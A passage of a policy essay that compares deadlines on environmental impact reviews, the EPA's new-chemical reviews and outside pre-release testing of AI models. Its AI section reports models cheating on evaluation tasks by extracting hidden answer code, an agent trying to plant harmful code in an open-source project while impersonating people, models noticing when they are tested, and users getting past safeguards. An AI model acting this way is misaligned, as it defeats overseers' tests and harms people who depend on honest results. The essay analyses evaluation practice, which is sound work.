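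Exemptions have a larger effect on the number of full reviews, and can also distort the statistics. Full statements are already only about 1 per cent of environmental reviews under NEPA. If an agency has five statements that take 18 months and five that take 48, the median is 33 months. If a new exclusion removes three of the slow ones, the median drops to 18 months, although no remaining review is any faster. An exclusion that removed easy projects could raise the median even if it saved a great deal of time. CEQ's figures do not show whether the whole system is faster. That would require measuring the time from a sponsor's first approach to the start of construction, including for projects that never had a statement.

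### Few checks on whether reviews are any good

For decades the EPA graded other agencies' draft environmental impact statements on how much damage the project would do and whether the document contained enough information. Tzoumis and Finegold (2000), in *Looking at the Quality of Draft Environmental Impact Statements over Time in the United States*, examined these grades up to 1997 and found no general improvement in quality, even after agencies had had more than 25 years of practice. The grades reflect one agency's opinion, and it is unknown how well they match real damage. They would still have been a useful baseline for studying the new limits, but the EPA stopped grading in 2018.

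Comparing a statement's predictions with the results of the finished project is a more direct check. Culhane (1987) did this in *The Precision and Accuracy of U.S. Environmental Impact Statements*, using 239 forecasts from 29 statements. Few forecasts were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly close to the result, and many were too vague to be wrong. The sample is small and dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and hardly anyone has repeated the comparison since.

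Without follow-up, neither defenders of long reviews nor advocates of short ones can show whether the additional pages improved the predictions. A vague forecast in a long document is not evidence that a hurried review would predict effects just as well. Agencies have little reason to find out, because NEPA places no general duty on them to return to a project after it is built and check whether the predictions were right.

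### Causes of delay

A time limit helps only if agencies are using time they do not need. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022) analysed about 41,000 Forest Service decisions from 2004 to 2020 in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, the best large study of why reviews take as long as they do. They found that choosing a less rigorous kind of review often did not lead to a faster decision. They attribute many delays to staff turnover, tight budgets, sponsors who were slow to supply information, and the requirements of other laws. The Forest Service mostly plans work on its own land, so these results may not apply to a private pipeline that needs permits from several agencies.

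The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends regulation, reviewed earlier research and similarly concluded that environmental review is rarely the main reason a project is late. This conclusion suits the group's interests, but it is consistent with the Forest Service data, and many projects stall because the money runs out or the sponsor redesigns them.

If sponsors cause much of the delay, a deadline on the agency may just move the wait to the period before the application is complete. If a staff shortage causes it, the deadline leaves the same people with less time for each review. Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Permitting Bill Hands Agencies a Stopwatch, Not Staff* (2026) points out that the Forest Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service have lost large shares of their employees in two years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) supports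 reform but also argues that Congress must provide the money to rebuild agencies if it wants them to issue permits well.

### What lawsuits reveal

Researchers know more about lawsuits than about the quality of statements, because courts keep records. Among 355 major transport and energy projects that completed a federal environmental study between 2010 and 2018, 28 per cent of those that needed a full statement faced a lawsuit before construction. Solar projects had the highest rate, at nearly two-thirds. A July 2025 study by Resources for the Future, an economic research organisation, found lower but still high rates for clean energy. According to Joule Post, nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects with full statements faced a challenge.

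The same study found that challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the rest. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster building, reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022 and found that lawsuits delayed energy projects by 3.9 years on average. The figures differ partly because cases that reach an appeals court last longest. Neither figure isolates the delay that lawsuits cause, because opponents tend to sue over large or badly sited projects, which would probably have been slower anyway, and some sponsors keep building during the case.

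Agencies won 71 per cent of the challenges to energy projects in the Breakthrough Institute's sample. Advocates of reform take this as a sign that most suits needlessly delay sound projects, but it could equally show that fear of being sued had made agencies careful. Agencies also lost more than a quarter of the cases, even though judges were already supposed to defer to them on technical questions.

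None of this establishes whether longer reviews hold up better in court. Simply comparing long and short reviews would be misleading, because controversial projects get both longer documents and more lawsuits, so long documents could appear to cause the suits. A better study would compare similar projects that faced different time limits and count the rulings that found a real omission. The Seven County ruling and the new law will make such a study harder, because if judges defer more and opponents have less to gain by suing, the government should lose fewer cases whether reviews improve or get worse.

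### Defensive paperwork or useful analysis

Advocates of shorter reviews argue that much of their length exists to satisfy judges. Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* argues that developers cannot predict whether a lawsuit will come, how long it will take or whether it will stop the project. This uncertainty raises borrowing costs and deters some projects. Agencies also have a reason to study every effect that a plaintiff might later raise, however unlikely it is to matter. The Utah railway's statement, for example, ran to 3,600 pages and still lost in the lower court.

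Delaying a clean energy project also harms the environment. A 500-megawatt solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output would generate about 1.4 million megawatt-hours in 15 months. If gas plants supply that electricity while the farm waits, they release roughly 550,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Some of the farm's benefit is only postponed, because it will still run for its full life once it opens, but its later electricity will probably displace cleaner power. Lavelle and Gearino (2026), in *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles*, report that clean energy advocates consider permitting reform crucial for replacing fossil fuels. In *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), the R Street Institute defends the new exclusions for installing better wires on existing power lines and upgrading existing gas pipelines, where much of the damage to the land has already happened.

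The clean energy argument for faster reviews does not support every fast procedure. The Interior Department's emergency procedure speeds up reviews of fossil fuel projects but excludes wind and solar. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) notes that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who helped write the new law, wanted it to increase renewable energy production, which the president has not been keen to support.

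Critics of short reviews are most convincing about public comment. Under Interior's procedures, the public cannot comment on a 14-day assessment. For a 28-day statement, the agency may allow about ten days for comment, compared with the usual 45 days for a draft (E&E News, *Interior plan slashes environmental reviews to 1 month*). Ten days is very little time for a rancher or a tribal government to find an expert and respond to a technical document. Tribes also objected to the 2026 bill, saying it removed requirements to consult them (Huntington, 2026, *Affordability and jobs act passes Senate*). Local people sometimes know about a spring or a burial ground that is in no database, and reviews exist to prevent such omissions. Since opponents can now sue only over issues they raised in their comments, a short comment period also limits what a court can examine later.

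Bookbinder openly acknowledges that long reviews also have a political use, because they give environmental groups a chance to organise and turn the public against a project. Whether one regards this as democracy or obstruction, it is separate from the quality of the analysis, so a study that found short reviews to be just as accurate would not address it.

Bookbinder is much less concerned about the 150-day limit on lawsuits, because people who have followed a review can decide quickly whether to sue, and usually want to. Bookbinder worries more about the rule that a project continues whatever the court finds, and expects it to give agencies a huge incentive to put minimal effort into reviews. In *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, published by the environmental law group Earthjustice, Sambhav Sankar (2026) likewise argues that the Act will be virtually impossible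 to enforce. Both oppose the law, and Bookbinder concedes that judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits over a poor review, since the agency usually reached the same decision again.

Both sides agree that the threat of losing a project in court has driven much of the effort in environmental reviews, but they disagree about what that effort was worth. Until now, a two-year limit pushed agencies to finish, while the courts gave them a reason to be thorough. With pressure from the courts much weaker, the depth of a review will depend more on the professional standards of the staff and their number.

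## The 90-day review of new chemicals at the US Environmental Protection Agency

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wants to make or import a chemical new to the United States must first notify the EPA, which has 90 days to review it. For forty years, the company could go ahead if the agency had not acted by day 90. In 2016 Congress amended the law to make companies wait until the EPA makes a finding about the chemical's risk. Because Congress kept the 90-day limit, comparing reviews before and after the change can show the effect of letting companies go ahead when the deadline passes.

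### How the EPA reviews a chemical

The 90 days begin after staff confirm that the company's notice is complete. Chemists, biologists, toxicologists and engineers estimate how the chemical would spread and break down, how much of it would reach workers and the public, and what harm it could do. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) lists 13 steps. In the last few, a case manager discusses the results and any restrictions with the company.

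Human health assessors often have little or no test data on a new chemical, so they infer its hazards from those of an "analogue", an existing chemical with a similar structure. Choosing an analogue depends partly on professional judgment, and competent toxicologists can disagree about which to use.

If the EPA finds that a chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead without restrictions. If the agency finds a risk, or lacks the information to judge, it issues an order that may require protective equipment or more tests, or limit releases into water.

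### The same deadline with a different default

Before 2016 the EPA typically completed a review for about 20 per cent of the notices it received, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023). It "dropped" the rest, and those chemicals could go on sale once the 90 days had passed. This default favoured the applicant, much as the presumption that an application is valid does at the patent office. The EPA must now make a finding on every chemical and consider all the chemical's reasonably foreseeable uses.

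Under the new default, reviewers who run out of time are more likely to delay a chemical wrongly than to clear one wrongly, which was the likely error under the old default. An overloaded office could once keep its queue short by dropping cases, and companies had no reason to object. Now each unfinished case gives a company reason to complain, because it is losing sales while it waits.

GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) gives the time from receipt to completion for the reviews that the EPA finished each year.

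| Year of completion | Within 90 days | 91 to 180 days | 181 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from 22 June) | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| 2020 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| 2022 (to 16 May) | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The first row is misleading because the 2016 count covers only the 192 days after the law changed, so few long reviews could appear in it. The later rows, like the figures for environmental statements, count reviews by the year they ended, so they may look worse in years when staff cleared old cases. But many cases were old, and in May 2022 the EPA was still reviewing 10 per cent of the notices it had received in 2018.

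The EPA does not accept that it missed these deadlines. Its rules let a company voluntarily suspend the 90-day period, and the agency obtained a suspension in almost every case. When it checked its records, it found 22 exceptions, which it attributed to data-entry errors. The EPA therefore counts almost none of its reviews as late, although they have usually taken months longer than 90 calendar days. Companies have a strong reason to agree to a suspension, because the EPA could otherwise find that it lacks information and restrict the chemical.

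Most of the extra work comes from the change of default. An agency that must make a finding on every chemical has about five times as many full assessments to do as one that completes a fifth of them. The delay also grew because the 2016 law widened the uses that reviewers had to consider, and the division that assessed hazards got no extra staff. Before 2016, the EPA could meet its deadline without finishing an assessment, so a good record on timeliness would have been weak evidence of how quickly it could do one.

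### Too few assessors

The FDA's deadlines came with fees that paid for more reviewers. Congress let the EPA charge fees too, but the agency received $2.7 million in 2019 and $5.5 million in 2020, after expecting about $20 million each year.

The office that runs the programme had the equivalent of about 300 full-time staff in 2018 and 305 in 2022, when it estimated that it needed 374. The shortage was worst among the human health assessors, who do the slowest part of the review. In June 2022 the New Chemicals Division had two and hoped to reach about 11. A reorganisation in October 2020 had worsened the shortage by permanently moving about 15 per cent of the new-chemicals staff to work on chemicals already in use.

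Companies also cause delay when they send new information, which they can do at any point. The EPA must then revise its assessment, and staff call this "rework". The EPA reported 218 completed risk assessments from January to May 2024, of which 26 were rework. That leaves about 38 first assessments a month, compared with about 36 notices and exemption requests received each month in the 2024 fiscal year. If the two counts cover the same kinds of case, the programme had little capacity left to reduce the backlog.

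In May 2025 the EPA announced that more than 130 additional experts would work on its backlogs of chemical and pesticide reviews. It said that reviews of more than 504 new chemicals were overdue. GAO's 2025 list of high-risk programmes, as summarised by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, says that the EPA still has difficulty meeting the 90-day deadline.

### Pressure on the scientists

In June 2021, four scientists who had assessed new chemicals complained to the EPA's inspector general, the agency's independent watchdog, that managers had harassed and retaliated against them. The Intercept (2021), which received a copy of the complaint, reports that they feared the consequences for public health. The day after they complained, an EPA official emailed the complaint, with the scientists' names, to everyone it mentioned. The official noted in the same email that the law probably protected the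 scientists as whistleblowers.

Managers and scientists largely agreed that they were under pressure. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024) on one of the scientists, managers consistently testified that 90 days was too short. They called the pressure from the agency's leaders to clear the backlog "intense", and one described it as "pushing us like animals in a farm". Most of the pressure fell on the human health assessors. A political appointee complained that particular assessors were "slow", and agency leaders thought their assessments were too "conservative".

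One witness testified that cases closed sooner when the assessor identified fewer hazards, because companies had less to dispute. An average case went back and forth between the EPA and the company two or three times. Disagreements between assessors and senior managers added to the delay because the office had no procedure for settling them.

One such dispute concerned a chemical that the scientist considered harmful to reproduction. The scientist relied on a study of a metabolite, a substance the body produces as it breaks the chemical down. Managers preferred a study of a similar chemical dissolved in peanut oil. The scientist objected that the body breaks down the oil with the same enzymes that turn the similar chemical into its toxic form, so less of it might become toxic and the study could make it look safer than it was. The company disputed the finding of reproductive harm, and in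 August 2020 the office's senior science adviser told the company that the EPA would remove the warning about it. The final assessment used the peanut-oil study.

Managers overruled a hazard finding after a company objected, while the office was under pressure to clear cases, but this case does not show that the managers were wrong. The adviser thought the company had made valid points, and the inspector general did not judge the toxicology. According to Truthout's *EPA Scientists Pressured to Downplay Harms From Chemicals During Trump Admin*, the 2024 reports dealt only with retaliation, and the inspector general was expected to address the scientific allegations later.

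| Allegation | Finding |
|---|---|
| A supervisor marked the scientist down for delays caused by scientific disagreement | Substantiated |
| Managers moved the scientist off new chemicals because of those disagreements | Substantiated |
| Managers denied the scientist a temporary post in retaliation | Not substantiated |
| A senior adviser shouted at the scientist to "delete these hazards" | Recorded as testimony, but harsh criticism alone did not count as retaliation in law |
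| Written appraisal standards rewarded fast reviews | No evidence in the 2021 standards |
| The changed assessments hid real dangers | Not decided |

An allegation is "substantiated" when investigators find that a protected disagreement contributed to a manager's action and the agency cannot show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The EPA could not show this for the appraisal or the transfer. The finding does not require proof that the managers set out to punish the scientist, and both denied doing so. The supervisor replied that the rating reflected several measures, including whether the scientist met deadlines, and that the EPA's strategic plan stressed those deadlines. The agency did not publish guidance on scientific disagreements until October 2020, after the period the appraisal covered.

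The rating for work on new chemicals fell by two levels, and the written comments cited delays from "differences of opinion". Even if the supervisor's defence is sincere, marking down lateness without asking about its cause will discourage scientists from raising objections.

The inspector general's 2023 audit found no 90-day requirement, quota or reward for speed in the division's written performance standards. That does not necessarily contradict this account, because the auditors were looking for explicit rules and read the standards for 2021, while the disputed appraisal covered 2020. A speed target can affect a scientist's career without appearing in any written standard, so an outside body looking for one should also read the appraisals.

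The evidence has limits. Federal News Network's *EPA scientists retaliated against over chemical safety disagreements, watchdog finds* reports that five scientists complained of retaliation and the inspector general substantiated the claims of three. In a companion *Report of Investigation* (2024), witnesses gave the same account of the backlog, but investigators did not substantiate the claims of the scientist in that case. Borst (2024), in *Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews*, reports that the EPA blamed pressure from the previous administration's political leadership. Nobody has counted how many assessments changed because of the backlog, so the reports do not provide an error rate.

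### What happens while a new chemical waits

Industry groups told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so a slow review prolongs people's exposure to the older ones. Michal Freedhoff, then the EPA official in charge of the programme, partly agreed. She told Congress in 2022 that reviews had delayed new chemicals and that some of these are designed to replace riskier ones.

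There is little evidence of how much harm review delays cause by keeping more dangerous chemicals in use. GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers for its 2025 report, and 16 said they had experienced delays. Eleven said the process had hurt relations with customers, and six said it gave existing chemicals a competitive advantage. GAO did not check all these statements, and the sample was too small to represent the industry. A manufacturer can also lose a sale to an older product that is no more dangerous than the new one. Testing whether delays cause this harm would require identifying the chemical that each delayed one was meant to replace and comparing their hazards.

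Still, the argument has some force, because the law makes new chemicals wait for a finding but lets old ones stay on sale without one. More than 86,000 chemicals are on the EPA's public list, and the agency has never evaluated most of them for serious risks.

Because of the same imbalance, people may be exposed for many years to a harmful chemical that reviewers clear by mistake. Once a chemical is on the market, the EPA is slow to restrict it. In December 2016 it began evaluating ten existing chemicals, including asbestos, and GAO found that the agency missed all but one of the deadlines after the first stage.

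The inspector general counted 3,830 completed reviews between June 2016 and November 2022, and the EPA did not bar a single chemical. The EPA mainly controls risk through conditions on how companies make and use a chemical, and a company that expects a ban may withdraw its submission first, so the lack of bans does not show that the review only delays products. A better test would be how often the EPA imposed conditions and whether they reduced exposure.

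An environmental group told GAO that companies could shorten the wait by sending complete information at the start. The EPA has since updated its rules on new chemical reviews. The group also objected to judging the programme by its speed at all, but speed does matter if a delayed chemical would have replaced a more dangerous one.

### Proposals to change the default again

Chemical trade groups now want Congress to revise the 2016 law, and Manufacturing Dive reports that this reverses their earlier position. At a March 2026 hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, supporters of reform argued that Europe and Asia approve some specialised materials in under three months, and that manufacturers do not send the most advanced of these materials to the United States.

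House Republicans released a draft bill in January 2026 that would speed up approvals and narrow the concerns the EPA may raise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). The bill would also give priority to chemicals needed for national security or critical supply chains, and to those with evidence of health or safety benefits, which would help with delayed substitutes.

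The Senate draft, released in February, focuses on new chemicals and may partly restore the old default. JD Supra's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* reports that Senator Alex Padilla, a Democrat, was concerned that the draft would allow approval if "a critically understaffed EPA" did not finish its analysis in time. *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill* (Borst, 2026) reports that environmental groups called the draft "worse than we could have imagined".

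If chemicals had been cleared automatically after 90 days without a decision, and reviewers had worked no faster, about 94 per cent of the chemicals the EPA finished reviewing in 2021 could have gone on sale before their review was over. With a 180-day limit, the share would have been 71 per cent. In practice the EPA would probably adapt, either by quickly ending reviews of the chemicals that looked safest, as it did before 2016, or by restricting chemicals it had not had time to understand. The first response would leave more time for riskier chemicals, but only if the initial sorting was reliable. The second would mean that fewer chemicals were wrongly cleared but more were restricted unnecessarily.

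Both committees combined these changes with a renewal of the EPA's authority to collect fees. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) said this authority would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) reports that the Senate draft would extend it by 20 years. An agency that needs the fees is less free to oppose a deadline in the same bill, even if it cannot meet that deadline.

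Non-governmental organisations challenge the EPA's decisions too, as well as companies. Bergeson (2026), in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, reports that two such organisations sued in August 2026 over the agency's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors. Such a lawsuit requires a decision to challenge, so if chemicals could enter the market because the review deadline had passed, opponents might have no written finding to dispute.

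## How long outside evaluators get to test AI models

Organisations that test AI models before release rarely have a fixed review period like the EPA's 90 days. They start when the developer gives them access, and pre-release testing ends when the developer launches the model. Documented periods range from three working days to about four weeks. Evaluators say the time is often too short and can name work they left undone, but it is much harder to show that a longer test would have changed a release.

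### Who tests the models

Two of the main evaluators are government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI access to unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent legal standing. AISI has been building its own testing team since November 2023.

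The private evaluators are more specialised. METR measures how well models complete long software tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone misuse biology.

Outside evaluators only advise the developer, which decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI staff wrote before February 2025, says the science is too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe. An evaluator that misses a dangerous ability can contribute to the model's release with weak safeguards, while overstating an ability can cause a wrongful delay. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) expects more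 time to reduce both errors, because evaluators could repeat tests and interpret the results with more context.

### The steps of an evaluation

Evaluators do much of their work before they see the model. They choose a path to harm, such as an attack on a company's network, and build tasks that require the same skills. In a common kind of cybersecurity task, the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Evaluators also try the tasks on people or existing models, so that they have scores to compare with the new model's. UK AISI writes its methods, scoring rules and a draft of the report in advance, so that testing can begin as soon as the model arrives.

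The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Evaluators reword the instructions, adjust settings, give the model extra training or look for ways around its safeguards. They also build a "scaffold", software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. A new model may need a different scaffold from the last one, so evaluators cannot finish this work beforehand. They must also keep the tasks they use for tuning separate from those they use for scoring, or they will overestimate the model's ability.

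After the tests have run, evaluators have to work out what the scores mean. A model may fail because a tool crashed or because it misunderstood the answer format (a spurious failure), or it may succeed by cheating. The transcript, a record of what the model did, usually shows which of these happened.

How evaluators treat cheating can greatly change a result. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

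| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it based this on OpenAI's own benchmark scores and the general trend. Anyone who looked only at the automatic scores could have been wrong by a factor of more than 20.

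Finally, the evaluator checks its analysis, writes it up and reports to the developer, ideally while there is still time to change the safeguards. Even accurate results may be of little use if testing ends the day before launch.

### Steps that take less time and steps that do not

Computers can run the tasks, and other AI models can grade the answers against a rubric once experts have checked that the grades agree with their own. AI can also help evaluators read transcripts. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

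Automated marking has its own errors. In 2025, METR gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks and found that the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. UK AISI advises against making strong claims based on automated testing alone.

Some evaluation steps take a minimum amount of time, however good the tools are. In a human uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it with ordinary tools such as a search engine. If the task takes a novice two weeks, the study takes at least two weeks. Experts doing open-ended testing also need time to follow up unexpected findings, which they can't prepare for in advance.

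UK AISI's essay describes three tiers of testing, which the institute treated as an ideal that it was still working towards.

| Tier | Kind of work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attack strategies, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes with human uplift studies | Several weeks |

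A worrying result in one tier triggers the next, so the models that most need examination take the longest to test. One week may be enough time for evaluators to find that a model needs closer testing, but not enough to do that testing. These durations date from about two years ago, and better tools have probably shortened the light tier most.

### Documented access times

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the fullest public list of access times. It quotes developers' system cards (the safety reports they publish with a model) and evaluators' own reports. An AI model produced the list, with human spot checks and corrections, and miclchen advises readers to check the originals. The table's entries for releases up to April 2026 come from this list. METR wrote in its newsletter that it received GPT-4.5 a week before release, which confirms the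 entry for that model.

| Model | Evaluator | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work took one week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release |
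| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | UK AISI | None |

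CAISI had about a week to test each of the two Claude Opus models. It spent at least two or three days of its week with Opus 4.5 trying to break the safeguards.

Little information is available on how long evaluators had access to models released since mid-2026. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes which versions of the model and which documents OpenAI supplied, but gives no dates. The entry for Mythos 5.1 comes from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that evaluation reports disclose the system tested, the elicitation methods and the resources available. The start and end dates of access would fit easily into that list.

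These periods are not strictly comparable because some are days of access and others are days of work. An evaluator that gets a model seven days before launch may not spend all seven testing it. Many outside tests have no published duration, and these could be longer or shorter than the ones in the table.

Documented testing times have both risen and fallen. METR's grew from six days in 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from about six working days for Opus 4.5 to three for Opus 4.6. Only METR's access to GPT-5 could have reached the 20 working days that the European Union's code of practice suggests for most evaluations, and only if it lasted until the launch.

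### What evaluators could not do in the time

In METR's test, o1-preview scored no higher than the best public model METR had tested, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound" its capabilities. A few changes to the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. With more time, METR might have fixed them and obtained a higher score, or confirmed that the model couldn't do the tasks.

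METR had a similar complaint about o3 and o4-mini the following spring. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying "we only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds". METR also said it expected more elicitation to raise the scores. A low score caused by weak elicitation is a dangerous error because it looks reassuring.

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it wanted to take significant time to develop. It received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Anthropic published Apollo's explanation in the system card, so readers at least knew that whether the model raised concerns was still an open question, which a hurried "no concerns found" would have hidden.

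Charnock and colleagues generalise from such cases, writing that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, and usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. The paper draws on published reports and discussions with experts, and includes no experiment comparing short windows with long ones. They also assume that staffing stays the same, so that more days mean more expert hours. That assumption would not hold for an evaluator with three other models to test in the same month.

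Outside evaluators can face limits on how much they use a model as well as how long they have it. In July 2026, testers told Axios that they sometimes had days where they once had weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several evaluators often had to share one connection to the model, and they soon reached its usage limit. A week on such a connection may allow fewer tests than two days of unrestricted use.

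The number of runs matters most for rare behaviour. In cybersecurity tests that Ticong describes, UK AISI recorded unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, mostly by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and posed as invented people to win the maintainer's approval. If every run had the same chance of such an action, an evaluator with time for only ten runs would have seen none about 43 per cent of the time. With 30 runs, that chance falls to about 8 per cent. For behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

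Testers described other problems to Axios besides lack of time. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. An extra two weeks would help with the first problem only if the evaluator also had the money to buy the details, and with the second only if it had a way to find out how the model behaves when unobserved.

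### Whether longer tests find more

The best evidence that a short test missed a danger would be a longer test of the same model, by the same evaluator, that found it. Clear examples are hard to find. METR got better results from o1-preview by adjusting its scaffold, which shows that a test can understate a model's abilities if it stops too early. But METR made those gains within the short testing window and could not say how much more the model could do.

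The unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 are a less direct example. UK AISI reported them a few weeks before Anthropic launched the next version, but no shorter test is known to have looked for the same behaviour and missed it. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, so the unusual set-up may explain the discovery better than the time available.

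Evaluators could test the effect of time by reporting on the same version of a model after a week and again after a month. If the second report rarely changed the conclusions, developers would have a good argument for short windows. Evaluators would need to keep their special access after launch, because the public version is often a poor substitute. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 DeepLearning.AI article, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 after its release. The model refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic's system passed others to a weaker model. Some testers also withheld private test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

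### The launch date and the evaluator's dependence

In practice, the company whose model is under review limits the testing time by setting the launch date. If the evaluator has not finished by then, the developer can release the model anyway. Unfinished testing therefore mostly harms the public and the evaluator's reputation, while a postponed launch harms the developer. Anthropic described the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as having "fairly short notice" and a "very rapid turnaround".

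Evaluators have little leverage over the date because access is voluntary. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies provide access and free use of their models. An evaluator that complains loudly risks losing both. "You have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios, adding that short windows and limited connections both seemed to result from this.

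Confidentiality terms add to this dependence. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes OpenAI contracts that require assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. The outputs of an unreleased model count as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews the work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depends on an assessor's findings.

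METR's experience of these reviews has been fairly good. METR (2025) reports that the only material edit to its work on OpenAI's gpt-oss models removed a comparison with an unpublished draft, and that its conclusions did not change. METR says its conclusions on GPT-5.6 Sol did not change either. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

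Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI shows how easily an evaluator can lose access. The decision came weeks after the institute reported on the misbehaviour of Mythos 5, but neither side has given a reason, and no published evidence connects the two events. Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests after the earlier incident, so it may have been acting out of caution. The Cabinet Office says the institute continues to work closely with Anthropic. Even if the decision had nothing to do with the report, other evaluators may wonder whether critical findings could lose them access.

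Evaluators still criticise the companies they depend on. METR publicly said it had tested o3 in a hurry, and Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6 is public. However, the number of criticisms they decided not to publish is unknown.

### Forty assessments

CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld. The number shows that the centre is active and that developers cooperate with it, but it is also a throughput figure, like the number of files a patent examiner closes. The easiest way for a centre with a fixed staff to raise it is to spend less time on each model.

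The total number of assessments includes tests of some unreleased models, but it does not separate them from tests of models already on sale, where a warning comes too late to affect the release. It also counts an automated check of a few days the same as a month of expert work. One of the centre's earlier tests found that users could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text, and Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. That test counts the same as one that found nothing because the evaluators had no time to look.

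Counting completed assessments also gives evaluators a reason to issue weak ones. If Apollo's managers had judged its staff by that count, a report based on a few days' work would have looked better than the decision Apollo made on Opus 4.6. The count also omits models that developers withhold from evaluators, so a body could lose access to the most dangerous model of the year and still report a record total. According to SecureWorld's article, CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its assessments change what companies release, rather than on how many it completes.

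### Earlier access and the cost of waiting

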